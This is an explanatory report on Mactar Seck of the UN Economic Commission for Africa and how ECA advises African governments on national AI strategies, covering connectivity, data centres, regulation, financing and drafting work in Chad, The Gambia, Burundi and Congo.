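# Mactar Seck and the Economic Commission for Africa on national AI strategies for African states

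## Who Mactar Seck is and why he wants African governments to plan for AI

Mactar Seck is a digital technology specialist who, until 2026, led the technology and innovation section of the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (ECA, also abbreviated UNECA), the UN's regional body for economic and social development in Africa. During his time there, African governments began to write national AI strategies, which are plans for how a country will develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) found that by October 2025 more than half of the twenty countries it reviewed had published or drafted a strategy, but few had attached a budget, a law or any monitoring.

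ECA helps African governments plan for AI, and Seck often spoke for it on digital matters. He bases his case for public planning on claims about young people, private investment and Africa's dependence on foreign technology. He made that case mostly while discussing digital policy as a whole, so it isn't immediately clear how much of it concerns AI strategies in particular.

### From Senegal to ECA

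Seck started in research. According to ICANNWiki's *Mactar Seck*, he worked in a France Telecom engineering group from 1991 to 1993 and then at Sonatel, Senegal's national telecommunications operator, where he ran the teleservices department from 1996 to 1998. His biography for the African IGF (2025), a forum on internet policy, adds that he earned a European patent on data and image compression and won the Senegalese president's science and innovation prize in 1996. He became executive secretary of Senegal's High Council of Industry in 1998, and later director general of the country's telecommunications regulator. He held that last post in September 2002, when he signed a nomination that Utsumi (2002) passed on in *Candidature au poste de membre du Comité du Règlement des radiocommunications*.

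He knew the telecommunications market from both the operator's and the regulator's side before he advised other governments on it. That may be why so much of his later argument is about how rules affect private investment.

He must have moved to ECA within a few years of that letter, since UNECA credited him with more than two decades of service at his farewell lecture in 2026. He was an economic affairs officer at ECA's office for Eastern Africa, and he still held that rank when Digital Watch published *ECA plans to establish AI research center in Congo Brazzaville*. By 2024 he headed the Technology and Innovation Section. MWC Kigali, a telecommunications conference, shortened this to "Chief of Innovations and Technologies" in *Mactar Seck* (2025). He was chief of a section for frontier and emerging technologies, innovation and digital transformation when he co-moderated and closed UNECA's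 *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* (2026).

The new names probably reflect a reorganisation more than a new job. In *Foreword from the Director*, Seck described a technology division with three sections that ECA planned to set up by 2025. He signed the foreword as chief of section, despite its title. His rank affects how much weight his words carry, because the executive secretary, Claver Gatete, directs ECA's staff.

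### An adviser that cannot bind anyone

The UN's Economic and Social Council created ECA in 1958. It has 54 member states and is based in Addis Ababa. Under its *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure* (1994), it may not act on a country without that government's agreement. It may carry out studies, make recommendations directly to governments and give them the advice they want, as far as its staff and budget allow and without duplicating the work of other UN bodies. It cannot legislate for member states or punish those that ignore it. An AI strategy that ECA helps to draft becomes national policy only when the government adopts it, and a later government can drop it.

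ECA is also separate from the African Union, the organisation of African states, though the two are close. In UNECA's *ECA and Google Sign Agreement to Foster and Accelerate Digital Transformation* (2024), the commission described itself as both a regional arm of the UN and part of Africa's institutional landscape. In *The ECA is laying the foundations for an African digital economy*, an interview with the journal *Global Africa*, Seck (2024) called ECA a think tank, "in a sense", and said that it had initiated or strongly supported many of the African Union's policies. For the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), however, the African Union Commission named many contributors, including Seck and his colleague Dereje Ashenafi, and thanked UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for technical support.

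### Strategies, policies and laws

A national AI strategy sets goals, usually with a list of actions and the bodies responsible for them. Senegal's is typical. The ministry in charge of the digital economy published it in 2023. It has a vision running to 2028, four objectives and six strategic orientations, according to the OECD's *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026). An AI policy, in the stricter sense, is narrower and contains more specific rules or guidance, for example on how a ministry may use AI to handle personal records. A law binds people and companies, and courts or regulators can enforce it. Governments often start with the strategy. Mozambique has drafted one while it works towards formal legal and regulatory frameworks, according to The African Mirror's *Mozambique moves to govern AI as more African states build laws*.

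Officials and experts often use these words interchangeably. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum 5 Bridging Digital Divide for Inclusive Growth Under the GDC* (2025), a session that Seck moderated, a panellist said that over 19 African countries had an AI policy. A few minutes later, an audience member repeated the figure as 19 national AI strategies. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) lists Lesotho both among the countries that have adopted a framework or strategy and among those still working on one. Anyone who quotes a number of African AI strategies should check what was counted.

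AI readiness is the extent to which a country has the infrastructure, data, skills, institutions and rules it needs to use and govern AI. A government may measure it before or while it writes a strategy. Gabon launched a readiness assessment with UNESCO in December 2023 and at the same time set up a national technical committee to draw up a strategy, according to UNECA's *ECA and Gabon explore accelerating economic diversification through AI*.

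### From a young population to home-grown technology

Ibrahima Kane, a jurist, and Mame-Penda Ba, the political scientist who edits *Global Africa*, interviewed Seck for the journal and asked how a turn to the digital economy could help the continent develop. Seck began by saying that Africans under 35 will make up 42 percent of the world's youth by 2050. He argued that young people become an economic strength only when they can work with new technologies, so they need training, above all in AI. He returned to this at the end of the interview and called training the one fundamental condition for Africa to profit from its population.

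Trained people also need infrastructure and employers, and Seck looked to private companies for both. He wanted conditions that would draw companies into building infrastructure, with governments as "facilitators" that support businesses and help markets grow. He also wanted African firms to be able to sell across the whole continent. In his view, these changes would move Africa from consuming technology to producing it. To show that the continent could do this, he pointed to Nollywood, Nigeria's film industry, and to emerging cultural industries in Ghana, Burkina Faso, Senegal and Morocco.

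Nollywood supports half of that conclusion. Nigerian filmmakers built a large industry with information technology, most of which other people had invented. A Lagos studio that edits its films with an AI model trained abroad produces films but consumes AI. Seck did not distinguish between making products with AI and making AI itself. African firms can earn money by building on AI if they have skills, connections and customers, which his argument roughly provides for. To make the underlying systems, they would also need computing power, data and a great deal of research, and Seck himself said later in the same interview that Africa does very little technology research.

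Under Seck's argument, governments would also have to do more than the word "facilitator" suggests. Africa's large young population needs training, and a company has limited reason to pay for it when competitors can hire away the people it trains. No investor can align the rules of 54 states. Seck asked for "attractive policies" at the national, sub-regional and continental levels to encourage development and private investment, and this is where public planning enters his case. He did not say who should pay for the training.

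In 2025 he added a condition more basic than all of these. *Electricity, Infrastructure, and Inclusion* (Benamara, 2025) reported him as saying at GITEX Africa, a technology trade fair, that "everything starts with electricity" and that without a reliable supply there can be no data centres and no progress in AI. He wanted a clear and comprehensive strategy for energy infrastructure. His ambitions had also grown. In 2024 he had spoken of Africa playing a key role in the world economy. At a session of the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, he said that Africa had the youth, knowledge and opportunity to lead the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the usual name for the current wave of digital and automated technology (quoted in Digital Watch, *Africa reflects on 20 years of WSIS at IGF 2025*, 2025).

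### Can states claim sovereignty over what they do not build?

Kane and Ba noticed that Seck kept using the word "sovereignty". Digital sovereignty is a state's or continent's ability to control the data, infrastructure and rules its digital economy depends on. They asked how African states could claim it when they could not produce the infrastructure central to that economy.

Seck agreed and added that Africa represented only 0.1 percent of global platforms and less than 1 percent of research in technology. But "you have to start somewhere," he said, and he saw a start in African states' growing awareness that they need digital sovereignty if they are to count in the future. He said ECA was helping them with training, intellectual property and regulatory tools to protect themselves. He did not expect change overnight, but he was confident that Africa could claim its digital sovereignty by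 2030.

The English and French versions of the interview differ on what Seck expected of 2030. In English he called it the time "when the Sustainable Development Goals are achieved", a very hopeful forecast for the UN's development targets. In the French version, *La CEA bâtit les bases d'une économie numérique africaine créatrice d'innovations*, Seck (2024) said "avant 2030, à la fin des objectifs" (before 2030, at the end of the goals), which can simply mean the end of the period the goals cover. The French is probably closer to what he said, since the interview credit in the English version is still in French. His French verb, *revendiquer*, means to lay claim to something, which one can do before having it.

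Even on the gentler reading, the reply answers only part of the question. Kane and Ba asked about infrastructure, and training, intellectual property and regulation do not supply data centres. Seck measured the problem in platforms and research, and he did not say what figure would be enough or how to reach it from 0.1 percent. He could have made a good defence by arguing that sovereignty could be about control more than manufacture. Few countries make their own chips, and a state with sound data law and a competent regulator has some hold over the foreign companies that run its servers. On that view, Seck named the right kinds of help, and 2030 is optimistic but not absurd.

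He had a better answer by the time of GITEX Africa. Benamara reported that he called there for data centres on African soil, because the continent hosts only a small fraction of the data it produces. He also wanted countries to pool their electricity, as Nigeria already does by supplying its neighbours. These proposals address what Kane and Ba had asked, but they make the 2030 date harder to believe, because power plants and data centres take years to finance and build. If sovereignty requires that infrastructure, the date looks out of reach. allAfrica's *Africa Risks Missing AI Revolution As UN Urges Borrowing* reports that in 2026 ECA told African finance ministers that the continent hosted less than one percent of the world's data centres, and called the shortfall a sovereignty problem as well as an economic one.

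### How directly he calls for national AI strategies

In the *Global Africa* interview, Seck discussed AI as a subject to teach, a field that overly strict regulation could hold back, and the focus of a research centre in Congo. He described his own job as helping countries with "digital policies and strategies". He did not say that every African country needs a national AI strategy, but nobody asked him whether they do. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, was asked that question in Apolitical's *A roadmap for AI sovereignty in Africa*. He replied that the pan-African strategy was mostly about giving countries a clearer view of AI's opportunities and risks.

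Seck came closest to arguing in writing that governments should plan for AI in a foreword he signed in 2024, before September. He named three obstacles to Africa's digital and environmental transition, including "inadequate policies for governing emerging technologies", a category that covers AI. However, the policies he went on to discuss dealt with digital identity, public digital systems, cyber diplomacy and the taxation of the telecommunications sector. He listed AI with coding and robotics among the skills young people should learn. He also wrote that ECA works to inform "national strategies", but through consultations on matters such as data governance and cybersecurity.

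Some of that foreword may not be in Seck's own words. He wrote that the new division would help formulate, adopt and implement technology policies, for the sake of competitive institutions, citizens' welfare and security. Nearly the same sentence appears, unsigned, in UNECA's *Africa Artificial Intelligence Innovations*. It reads like standard office wording, so it is weak evidence of Seck's own beliefs.

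Other people at ECA's meetings have been more explicit about AI. UNECA's *Africa needs effective policies and infrastructure to prosper from artificial intelligence* (2024) reports a call for policy from a panel in Zimbabwe. Gatete spoke there, mainly about connectivity and energy, but the article does not quote Seck. In Global Issues' *UNECA Warns Africa Risks Remaining Uncompetitive, Urges AI Adoption* (2026), Seck's ECA colleague Mama Keita said that digital platforms built on AI and other new technologies could reduce poverty and create jobs.

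In unscripted remarks, Seck tends to emphasise cooperation between countries. The captions for the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025) do not name the ECA speaker, but Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025) identifies him as "Dr. Maktar Sek". He complained that African policy was fragmented. On AI, he said "the big problem is we don't know what has happened in the continent", and proposed a shared online catalogue of AI projects. The national frameworks he mentioned were for data governance. He also said Africa aspires to lead in digital technology by 2050, two decades after the date he had set for sovereignty.

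The day before, as moderator of Internet Governance Forum Open Forum 5, he had told a panel of ministers that he wanted a joint project from them, not a description of what each country was doing. A panellist from Smart Africa, an alliance that works towards a single African digital market, said that no country on the continent could succeed in AI alone. An audience member then asked why 19 countries had each written their own AI strategy when they could share one. Seck thanked the speaker and moved on. He had only ten minutes for the whole audience, so his silence proves little, but he did not take a clear opportunity to defend national AI strategies.

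He had given *Global Africa* something like an answer six months earlier, when he said that the approach must be national, sub-regional and continental at the same time. National AI planning fits that approach and follows from the rest of his argument. If young people need AI training, investors need predictable rules and data centres need power, a government has to decide who does what, in what order and with whose money. Seck stated those needs, but the explicit call for each state to write an AI strategy is an inference from them.

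## What a national AI strategy should contain

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), to which Seck contributed, calls on member states to write national AI strategies in open consultation with companies, universities and civil society.

Seck set out his own priorities in the *Global Africa* interview and at two sessions of the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. At Open Forum 5, he organised the discussion around the five objectives of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement: connectivity, inclusion, data governance, cybersecurity and AI. The next day, at Open Forum 43, he said he would focus on four challenges facing the continent. He numbered only two, fragmented policy and poor connectivity, but later discussed gaps in digital inclusion and cybersecurity threats, which the summary published with the transcript lists as the other two.

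These lists were for digital policy in general, but they also apply to AI strategies because AI services need networks, data and trained staff, as other digital services do. Two texts from a meeting of African finance ministers in Tangier in April 2026 give more detail: UNECA's *Economic Report on Africa 2026* (2026) and its *Draft ministerial statement* (2026), which is written in the ministers' name. Both cover "frontier technologies", which include biotechnology and blockchain as well as AI, so not all of their advice is specific to AI.

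### Connectivity and electricity

Seck told *Global Africa* that 38 percent of Africans were online in 2024, up from 2.6 percent in 2000. The figure was 25 percent in rural areas, and women trailed men by 13 percentage points. At Open Forum 43 he said that the overall figure had risen by only one point since the end of 2023, which he called unacceptable.

The African Union, citing the International Telecommunication Union, put internet use at 40 percent in 2023, three points above Seck's number for the same year. Given that gap, a one-point rise means little. By either estimate, around six in ten Africans are offline. In rural areas it is three in four, and a crop-advice service that needs an internet connection can't reach them. That is a problem for plans to use AI in farming, which the African Union lists first among its priority sectors.

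Seck blamed cost, missing infrastructure, low digital literacy, poor policy and too little private involvement. One of his remedies was to change how governments tax the technology sector, which he said they treat as a source of revenue. He argued that better-chosen rates would bring more people online and create jobs, and that total revenue would rise because health, education and finance all depend on the sector. He could well be right where taxes on phones and data keep people offline. But if a better rate means a lower one, the treasury loses revenue immediately and has to wait for growth in the rest of the economy to make up for it.

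Fatou Blondin Diop, who chairs Senegal's universal service fund, gave an example of a usable connectivity plan at Open Forum 5. The fund aims to connect 1,550 localities by 2029 for 80 billion CFA francs and expects to reach nearly two million people, according to the Internet Governance Forum summary. That is about 40,000 CFA francs a person, a figure specific enough for a finance minister to accept or reject the plan.

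Electricity is a harder problem. Seck complained at Open Forum 43 that people talk about digital technology and forget energy, although 700 million Africans have no electricity. A government has to decide how to divide new power between homes and data centres, which use a lot of it.

### Data centres and the power to run them

In the executive summary of its *Economic Report*, UNECA suggests investing in data centres and power generation together. Lenders hesitate to finance a power station with no committed buyer. A data centre uses electricity day and night, so its owner can sign a long-term contract to buy the output, and the power company can borrow against that contract. UNECA's draft statement encourages such contracts for data centres that run on renewable energy, provided they don't strain the national grid.

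This means that if the data centre can't find customers, the power station may lose its buyer as well. Africa Business' *Africa Data Centre Market 2026* (2026) advises investors against speculative building for this market. But Adil El Youssefi, who runs a data centre company, says in Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes data sovereignty and digital independence* that Africa needs ten times its present capacity. He would profit from the expansion, though he may also know the demand better than most. Akwagyiram (2026), in *Africa’s data center growth needs power sector overhaul*, reports another executive's view that governments must open their power markets if they want private investors to supply the electricity.

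The usual argument for building data centres in Africa is that the continent has a tiny share of the world's total. In the draft statement, ECA puts that share at less than 1 percent of centres, based on a post on the blogging site Medium. Global Issues reported ECA as giving the same share for capacity, which is different because one large centre can hold more computers than dozens of small ones. Africa is probably short on either measure, but a government should find out what its own hospitals, banks and companies would use before it copies a continental target.

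The strategy should also specify which data and computing to keep in the country. Mama Keita, ECA's deputy executive secretary, singled out medical, financial and security data as a problem when stored abroad. A country could hold those records itself and rent foreign computing for the rest. It could also share a centre with its neighbours, as the draft statement proposes for both data storage and high-performance computing. Sharing spreads the cost but places some countries' records in another country, so the partners would need to agree beforehand whose courts and police could access them.

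### Data and cybersecurity

Seck called data the "new oil" in the interview, and ECA uses the same phrase in the *Economic Report*. The comparison overstates the value of raw data. Records from ten hospitals that describe illnesses differently are of little use until they are cleaned and joined, and ECA itself describes African datasets as fragmented and costly to process. At Open Forum 5, Maha Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian member of parliament, likewise said that Africa didn't integrate its datasets. She also said they were the largest in the world, which is hard to reconcile with Africa Renewal's figure that the continent generates less than 1 percent of global data. The African Union points to a more specific shortage of data for systems that understand African languages and speech.

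The draft statement calls on every country to pass a comprehensive data protection law and have an independent data protection authority. A government would still have to decide which public records AI developers may use and on what terms, and who will pay to record languages that no company finds profitable. It would also need to know who is missing from its records. Seck said at Open Forum 43 that 500 million Africans have no legal form of identity. Software that picks welfare recipients from official registers could leave them out.

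Seck told *Global Africa* that "cybercrime represents 10% of Africa's GDP," but he didn't say where the figure came from, or whether he meant money stolen, business lost or something wider. As a measure of losses, it is very hard to believe. The African Union puts the continent's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, so a tenth would be $340 billion a year. In the same interview, Seck said he expected Africa's whole digital economy to be worth $180 billion by 2025, little more than half that amount. A national strategy should not use the 10 percent figure without a source and a definition.

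Seck also argued that crime could make other digital investments useless, which is plausible and supports the case for cybersecurity whatever the total. Xinhua's *Experts call for deeper collaboration against cyber threats in Africa* (2026) reports Keita as saying that criminals already use AI to automate attacks and produce disinformation. She wanted African countries to use AI to detect threats. Many would first need the basic equipment to fight cybercrime, which ECA says they lack. The draft statement asks each country for a cybersecurity strategy and a national agency.

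Governments must also decide whether to ratify the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. The Union adopted it in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023. Seck said that 14 countries had ratified it, while other counts given at the session were as high as 17. He said that ECA had asked countries about the treaty, that they had answered that it needed adapting, and that ECA was working with the African Union to update it.

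### Skills, starting with reading

At Open Forum 43, Seck wanted training for policymakers, members of parliament and women who run businesses, as well as for the young people at the centre of his argument. The draft statement invites governments to make computer science and digital literacy compulsory in primary and secondary schools. It also proposes adding practical modules on AI, robotics and equipment maintenance to vocational courses, and setting up retraining centres with private companies. It reports that only half of African countries teach information technology in school, compared with 85 percent elsewhere, although those figures come from a 2019 World Bank article.

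In the *Economic Report*, UNECA estimates that only 13 percent of African children can read and understand a simple story by the age of ten. An education ministry can add AI to the timetable fairly quickly, but pupils who can't read won't learn much from the lessons. If the estimate is even roughly right, many ministries could do the most for AI by teaching children to read.

That would take most of a generation to show results, and a country also needs specialists sooner. ECA puts enrolment in higher education at 9 percent in Africa and 42 percent worldwide. The African Union wants governments to build a national pool of AI researchers and data scientists and to keep them from leaving. University places and research salaries use money that could go to primary schools, so a strategy should specify how to divide the budget.

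### How strictly to regulate

In the interview, Seck said that ECA stresses the need to avoid "overly strict regulations" that could hold back innovation in AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology. He gave no example of such a regulation.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy proposes many safeguards, including independent institutions that can oversee AI, enforce standards and offer a remedy to people whose rights a system violates. It also proposes public registers that list the AI systems in use, the groups they may affect and any incidents they cause. A regional ethics board would review research groups' plans for new large-scale systems. Seck was one of many contributors and may not have agreed with all of this.

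Seck co-moderated the 2026 regional dialogue that produced the Addis Ababa declaration on AI governance. UNECA lists human rights, transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" among the consultation's aims, alongside open-source software and open AI models, though the declaration may not call for all of them. Still, Seck helped run a meeting about safeguards less than two years after he had warned against too much regulation.

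There is a good case for his warning. The African Union cites a count of more than 2,400 organisations working on AI innovation in Africa, 41 percent of them startups. A large foreign company can afford a compliance department and a company of five people can't, so heavy rules could protect the firms Seck wants Africa to depend on less. Enforcing rules also takes inspectors who understand the technology, and AI specialists are scarce. If a state requires licences but has nobody competent to issue them, honest companies wait while others try to bribe officials.

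Supporters of safeguards can point to people who can't avoid a bad system. Unlike a farmer who can delete an app that gives poor advice, someone wrongly rejected by a welfare agency's software can't go to another agency, and needs a person with the authority to review the decision. The African Union warns that systems trained on biased data can deepen discrimination, and that AI can aid unlawful surveillance of citizens. Governments often carry out that surveillance themselves, which is a strong reason to make the overseer independent of them. CIPESA (2026), a digital policy organisation, published a joint civil-society statement before the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July. The signatories argued that AI innovation had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and called for governance grounded in human rights. If they're right, light regulation would mostly remove constraints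 on foreign companies.

In practice the two positions are fairly close. The African Union itself recommends "agile" regulation based on risk, under which a tool for diagnosing patients would face tougher rules than one for sorting photographs. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test a product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. Lacina Koné, the director general of Smart Africa, similarly asked for safeguards without "rigid regulation" at Open Forum 5, according to the Internet Governance Forum captions.

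Deciding which uses are risky enough for strict rules is hard, and Seck's warning is too general to help. The African Union suggests that governments first enforce their existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and competition, then look for gaps. It also calls for standards for the AI that public bodies buy. Those standards seem the best place to add new rules, because they would protect people from systems they can't refuse without affecting most small companies.

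### Rules that work across borders

Seck proposes a digital single market within the African Continental Free Trade Area to address fragmented policy. At Open Forum 43, he illustrated how far away that market is by saying that Africa has around 130 digital payment systems, more than 100 of which can't communicate with each other.

AI rules could diverge in the same way. A company whose medical software satisfies the regulator in Senegal might have to prove its safety again in Mali. To prevent that, governments need common definitions, similar risk categories and a willingness to accept each other's tests. Their strategies and spending priorities can still differ.

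The organisations that promote harmonisation may be part of the difficulty. A member of the audience at Open Forum 43 pointed out that they work from different policy frameworks, so neighbouring countries could each follow good advice and end up with incompatible rules. Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's minister for information and technology, had complained the day before about duplicated programmes and said that Smart Africa had admitted to some duplication.

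Small groups of countries may agree on a common AI framework sooner than the whole continent. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* that the advocacy organisation Niyel led that project and announced it in July 2026. Agreement is easier among six governments that share a language than among 54 that don't, although each of the six still has to put the framework into practice at home.

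### Who pays

At Open Forum 5, Seck asked Hossam Elgamal, a speaker from the private sector, how to fund digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. Elgamal said that such projects received about $1.2 billion between 2017 and 2021. Donor governments supplied about 60 percent, development banks 23 percent and private donors the rest. Seck replied that he liked the answer but that Elgamal hadn't said where to find the money. Seck had a point, because most of the money Elgamal described was aid, and at Open Forum 43 Tobias Thiel of GIZ, the German development agency, raised the problem of shrinking budgets for international cooperation.

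According to MyJoyOnline, ECA's 2026 *Economic Report* says that governments should borrow, raise more revenue at home and draw on pension and sovereign wealth funds, because "public budgets alone will not suffice". allAfrica also reported a call for more borrowing. In the executive summary, however, ECA says that high debt payments already limit what governments can spend on development, and it hopes that reforms to credit ratings, debt resolution and global taxation will reduce reliance on "costly external borrowing". These positions are consistent if ECA wants governments to borrow more cheaply, or from their own savers. The journalists may also have used "borrow" as shorthand for raising money on financial markets.

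Debt is a serious objection either way. African public debt averaged about 63 percent of GDP in 2025, and interest payments took nearly 15 percent of government revenue, according to Political Economist's *Africa’s economic growth to rise to 4.0% in 2026*. Participants at an ECA event during the same Tangier conference heard that African countries must strengthen their debt governance, according to UNECA's *Africa urged to strengthen debt governance through data and technology* (2026).

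Governments have a much better case for borrowing to build power stations than to buy servers. A power station can run for decades and supply homes if the data centre fails. Servers wear out in a few years, and a country that borrows dollars to import them may still be repaying the loan after it has scrapped them. Local pension funds lend in local currency, which removes the exchange-rate risk but exposes people's retirement savings if a project fails.

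The draft statement proposes loan guarantees and blended finance, which use public money to cover some of the risk and attract private lenders. It also calls for governments to honour a commitment to spend 1 percent of GDP on research and development by 2030. Leaders announced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali in 2025. Its planned fund of $60 billion, reported in CADE's *The Africa Declaration on AI*, is fifty times the sum Elgamal described.

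### Which risks the plans cover

The African Union's list of risks is the broadest, covering bias, privacy, job losses, gender inequality, copyright, election manipulation, the misuse of indigenous knowledge, and the energy and fresh water that data centres consume. ECA concentrates on the economy. In the executive summary it names lost jobs, wider inequality, mismatched skills and gender gaps, along with the security risks of storing data abroad. It doesn't mention biased systems, surveillance or disinformation. Seck brought up disinformation at Open Forum 43, and cybercrime and unequal access in both the speech and the interview. He didn't discuss bias or job losses in either.

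ECA's officials have been franker about jobs than its draft statement. According to the draft, AI and automation could produce a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030. Keita told the ministers' experts that this is the difference between 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones, and warned that losses tend to come faster. An African government also can't tell from a worldwide figure whether any of the new jobs will be in its country. The draft does at least call for retraining and support for workers displaced by automation.

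The largest dangers get less attention. allAfrica (2026) carried a UN account of the July dialogue in Geneva that asked whether AI could benefit humanity without "catastrophic harm". ECA's executive summary doesn't mention AI that escapes human control or helps somebody build a weapon, and Seck didn't raise either danger in the interview or at Open Forum 43. The African Union comes closer to addressing them. It cites a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that calls on states to maintain human control over AI, and it asks governments for rules on the safety of "advanced and complex" systems.

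An African state that imports AI for its hospitals or power grid is exposed to the ways that AI can fail, though its government may see these failures as problems for the countries that build such systems. The state could require suppliers to report serious incidents, and it could keep staff who know how to run the service when the AI is switched off.

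## How ECA helps governments write and carry out AI policy

Writing a national AI strategy requires knowledge of electricity contracts, data law and machine learning, and few ministries employ people who understand all three. ECA provides some of that expertise. It drafts strategies, trains officials, sets up research centres, builds shared data systems and brings governments together to agree on positions for UN negotiations.

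### From a request to an approved draft

ECA's work in The Gambia shows how it helps governments draft strategies, although this one covered digital identity and digital transformation, not AI. According to UNECA's *Validation of The Gambia’s National Digital ID and Digital Transformation Strategy* (2024), the country's communications ministry started the project in December 2022, with expertise and money from ECA. They held talks around that year's Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa, and consultations in The Gambia followed in January 2023. ECA then led eight months of further consultation and drafting. The last step was a validation workshop in Banjul on 16 and 17 May 2024, where officials and other interested parties met to review and approve the draft. Seck led the technical discussions with Lang Loum, the ministry's director of e-government.

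The process took seventeen months, and ECA's drafting took about half of that time. The strategy covers 2023 to 2028, so more than a year of it had passed before the workshop met.

The participants came from the ministries, the immigration departments and the police. UNECA names no company or civil society group among them, though some may have taken part in the earlier consultations. Police and immigration officers will probably use the identity database, but no one in Banjul clearly represented the people it might wrongly leave out. The minister did promise strict measures to protect privacy. An AI strategy that went through the same steps could also lack input from the people it affects.

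### Chad's AI strategy

ECA has since led the drafting of Chad's national AI strategy, which the government had not yet adopted in October 2026. UNECA's *Chad moves towards adopting its national artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) describes several months of consultations and technical work, which ECA led with the telecommunications ministry and a national committee. Officials, experts and partners reviewed the draft at a "pre-validation" workshop in N'Djamena on 8 October.

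The draft covers 2027 to 2035 and prioritises agriculture, public administration, security and defence, education, and health. Seck told the workshop that by 2035 AI should help every Chadian get healthcare, information and public services "in a language they understand", while respecting their rights. Chad has more than a hundred languages, so the shortage of African language data will be a serious obstacle. Rights will be hardest to protect in security and defence, because armies and intelligence services rarely let outsiders inspect their systems.

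Chad also seems to lack the money for the strategy. The ministry's inspector general told the workshop that Chad now had to "mobilise the necessary resources". Seck had made a similar point the day before, when Chad validated a separate data governance strategy. UNECA reported him saying that the data strategy would mean something only if institutions owned it, financed it sustainably and turned it into concrete actions.

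ECA helped produce that data strategy in under five months. The work began with a three-day assessment in May 2026, followed by three days of training and a workshop on the preliminary findings, according to UNECA's *Chad joins Africa’s unified data governance and AI readiness movement* (2026). Fifty people reviewed the finished text in October.

Part of the speed may come from a template. Burundi validated its own data strategy in November 2025, and UNECA's *Burundi Validates National Data Governance Strategy* (2025) calls it "systematically co-created from the ground up". Yet the strategy's seven headings, which run from governance and law to the data economy, match those in Chad's almost word for word. ECA isn't hiding the resemblance, since Seck called Burundi's process a "powerful blueprint" for other countries.

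There are also good reasons to use common headings. ECA ran the Burundi project to put the African Union's data policy framework into practice, and common headings make it easier to compare national rules and fit them together. Both countries also belong to the Economic Community of Central African States, which validated a regional data framework in October 2026, according to UNECA's *Technology, Innovation, Connectivity and Infrastructure*. But a poor country can't do seven things at once, and a government that starts from a ready-made outline may never consider which two or three to fund first.

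Chad's appears to be the only national AI strategy that ECA has a documented role in drafting. Burundi held a validation workshop for its AI strategy in April 2026, but iAfrica's report doesn't mention ECA. For Gabon, ECA published the programme of an April 2026 event that included a workshop on drafting the national AI strategy. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that officials and development partners had reviewed a draft by late November. ECA may have helped to write that draft, but hosting a workshop on the strategy doesn't establish that it did.

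### Training, and how to tell whether it worked

Training usually accompanies the drafting, because the officials who approve a strategy will have to carry it out. In Chad, 45 people trained for three days on subjects such as data protection, infrastructure and data sharing. In Burundi, ECA co-led a similar workshop for nearly 50 people.

ECA also helps governments carry out their plans. It says it has supported Ethiopia's digital identity programme since 2019. It recruited consultants, paid for staff to attend industry events and helped buy a licence for software that checks the quality of biometric data, such as fingerprints. This kind of help is fairly easy to judge, since the programme can count the bad records the software catches.

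The effects of training on policy are harder to see. A ministry might, for example, rewrite a contract so that a supplier must report failures, or a data protection authority might start to investigate complaints. ECA mostly publishes outputs, such as the number of people trained. It reports that its coding camps for girls have trained over 35,000 participants in eight countries since 2020. The camps may well have changed some of those participants' lives, but the figure is not evidence of an effect on AI policy.

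Even ECA's output figures need careful reading. In May 2025, ECA said the robotics programme it supports with Google had reached nearly 9,000 students in 14 countries. Six months later, it said more than 40,000 had benefited. The programme may have grown very quickly, or ECA may have begun to count people more loosely.

The training in Chad also introduced officials to the Government AI Campus, a free online platform run by Apolitical, a company that offers courses to public servants. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gave the platform $5 million, according to Tech.eu's *Apolitical granted $5M from Google.org for government AI training* (2024). Apolitical (2026) says that 500,000 public servants have been trained in 163 countries and that 75 percent of those on the platform report more confidence with AI tools. Greater confidence after a short course could lead officials to ask suppliers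 better questions, but it could also lead them to stop asking for advice.

### The research centre in Brazzaville

ECA's most ambitious AI project is a research centre in the Republic of the Congo, known as ARCAI in English and CARIA in French. The government and ECA signed a memorandum on it in March 2021. That November, experts reviewed the plans over three days, according to UNECA's *ECA concludes a validation workshop on Artificial Intelligence Center in Congo Brazzaville* (2021). They approved an online course, due to start in January 2022, and commented on a draft curriculum for a master's degree in AI and data science. Seck said the centre would study the legal, ethical, economic and social implications of AI and build tools and products.

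Congo's first artificial intelligence research centre opened at Denis Sassou-Nguesso University, outside Brazzaville, on 24 February 2022. According to Wundef's *Congo launches first Artificial Intelligence research centre*, the authorities planned at least six research projects for its first academic year, in fields such as computer vision and robotics. At the inauguration, Julie Owono asked those present to "go beyond the effects of announcements" and put real resources into research and the training of engineers, as quoted in ActuIA's *Congo*.

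Later events have supported her warning. Congo passed the law creating the centre only in May 2024, and the government approved its statutes in July 2025, more than three years after the opening. The statutes, printed in full in the Journal officiel de la République du Congo (2025), make the centre responsible for proposing national AI strategies, so it could eventually do for Congo what ECA did for Chad. They also give ECA one of nine votes on the centre's board. The Congolese state holds the other eight, so ECA can argue for independent research but can't require it.

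The centre has produced at least one working product, an online platform that teaches young people information technology and communication skills, according to Africa Arbitration's *Congo launches platform to train Youth in Digital Skills*. There seems to be no public count of its students, graduates or research papers, and no sign yet that it has produced a national strategy. UNECA's project page, *AI Research Center, Congo Brazaville*, gives the official launch as the key result. Researchers there may have taught and published without ECA keeping track, but that would be surprising, since UNECA's *From innovation to impact* (2025) calls the centre a "flagship institution".

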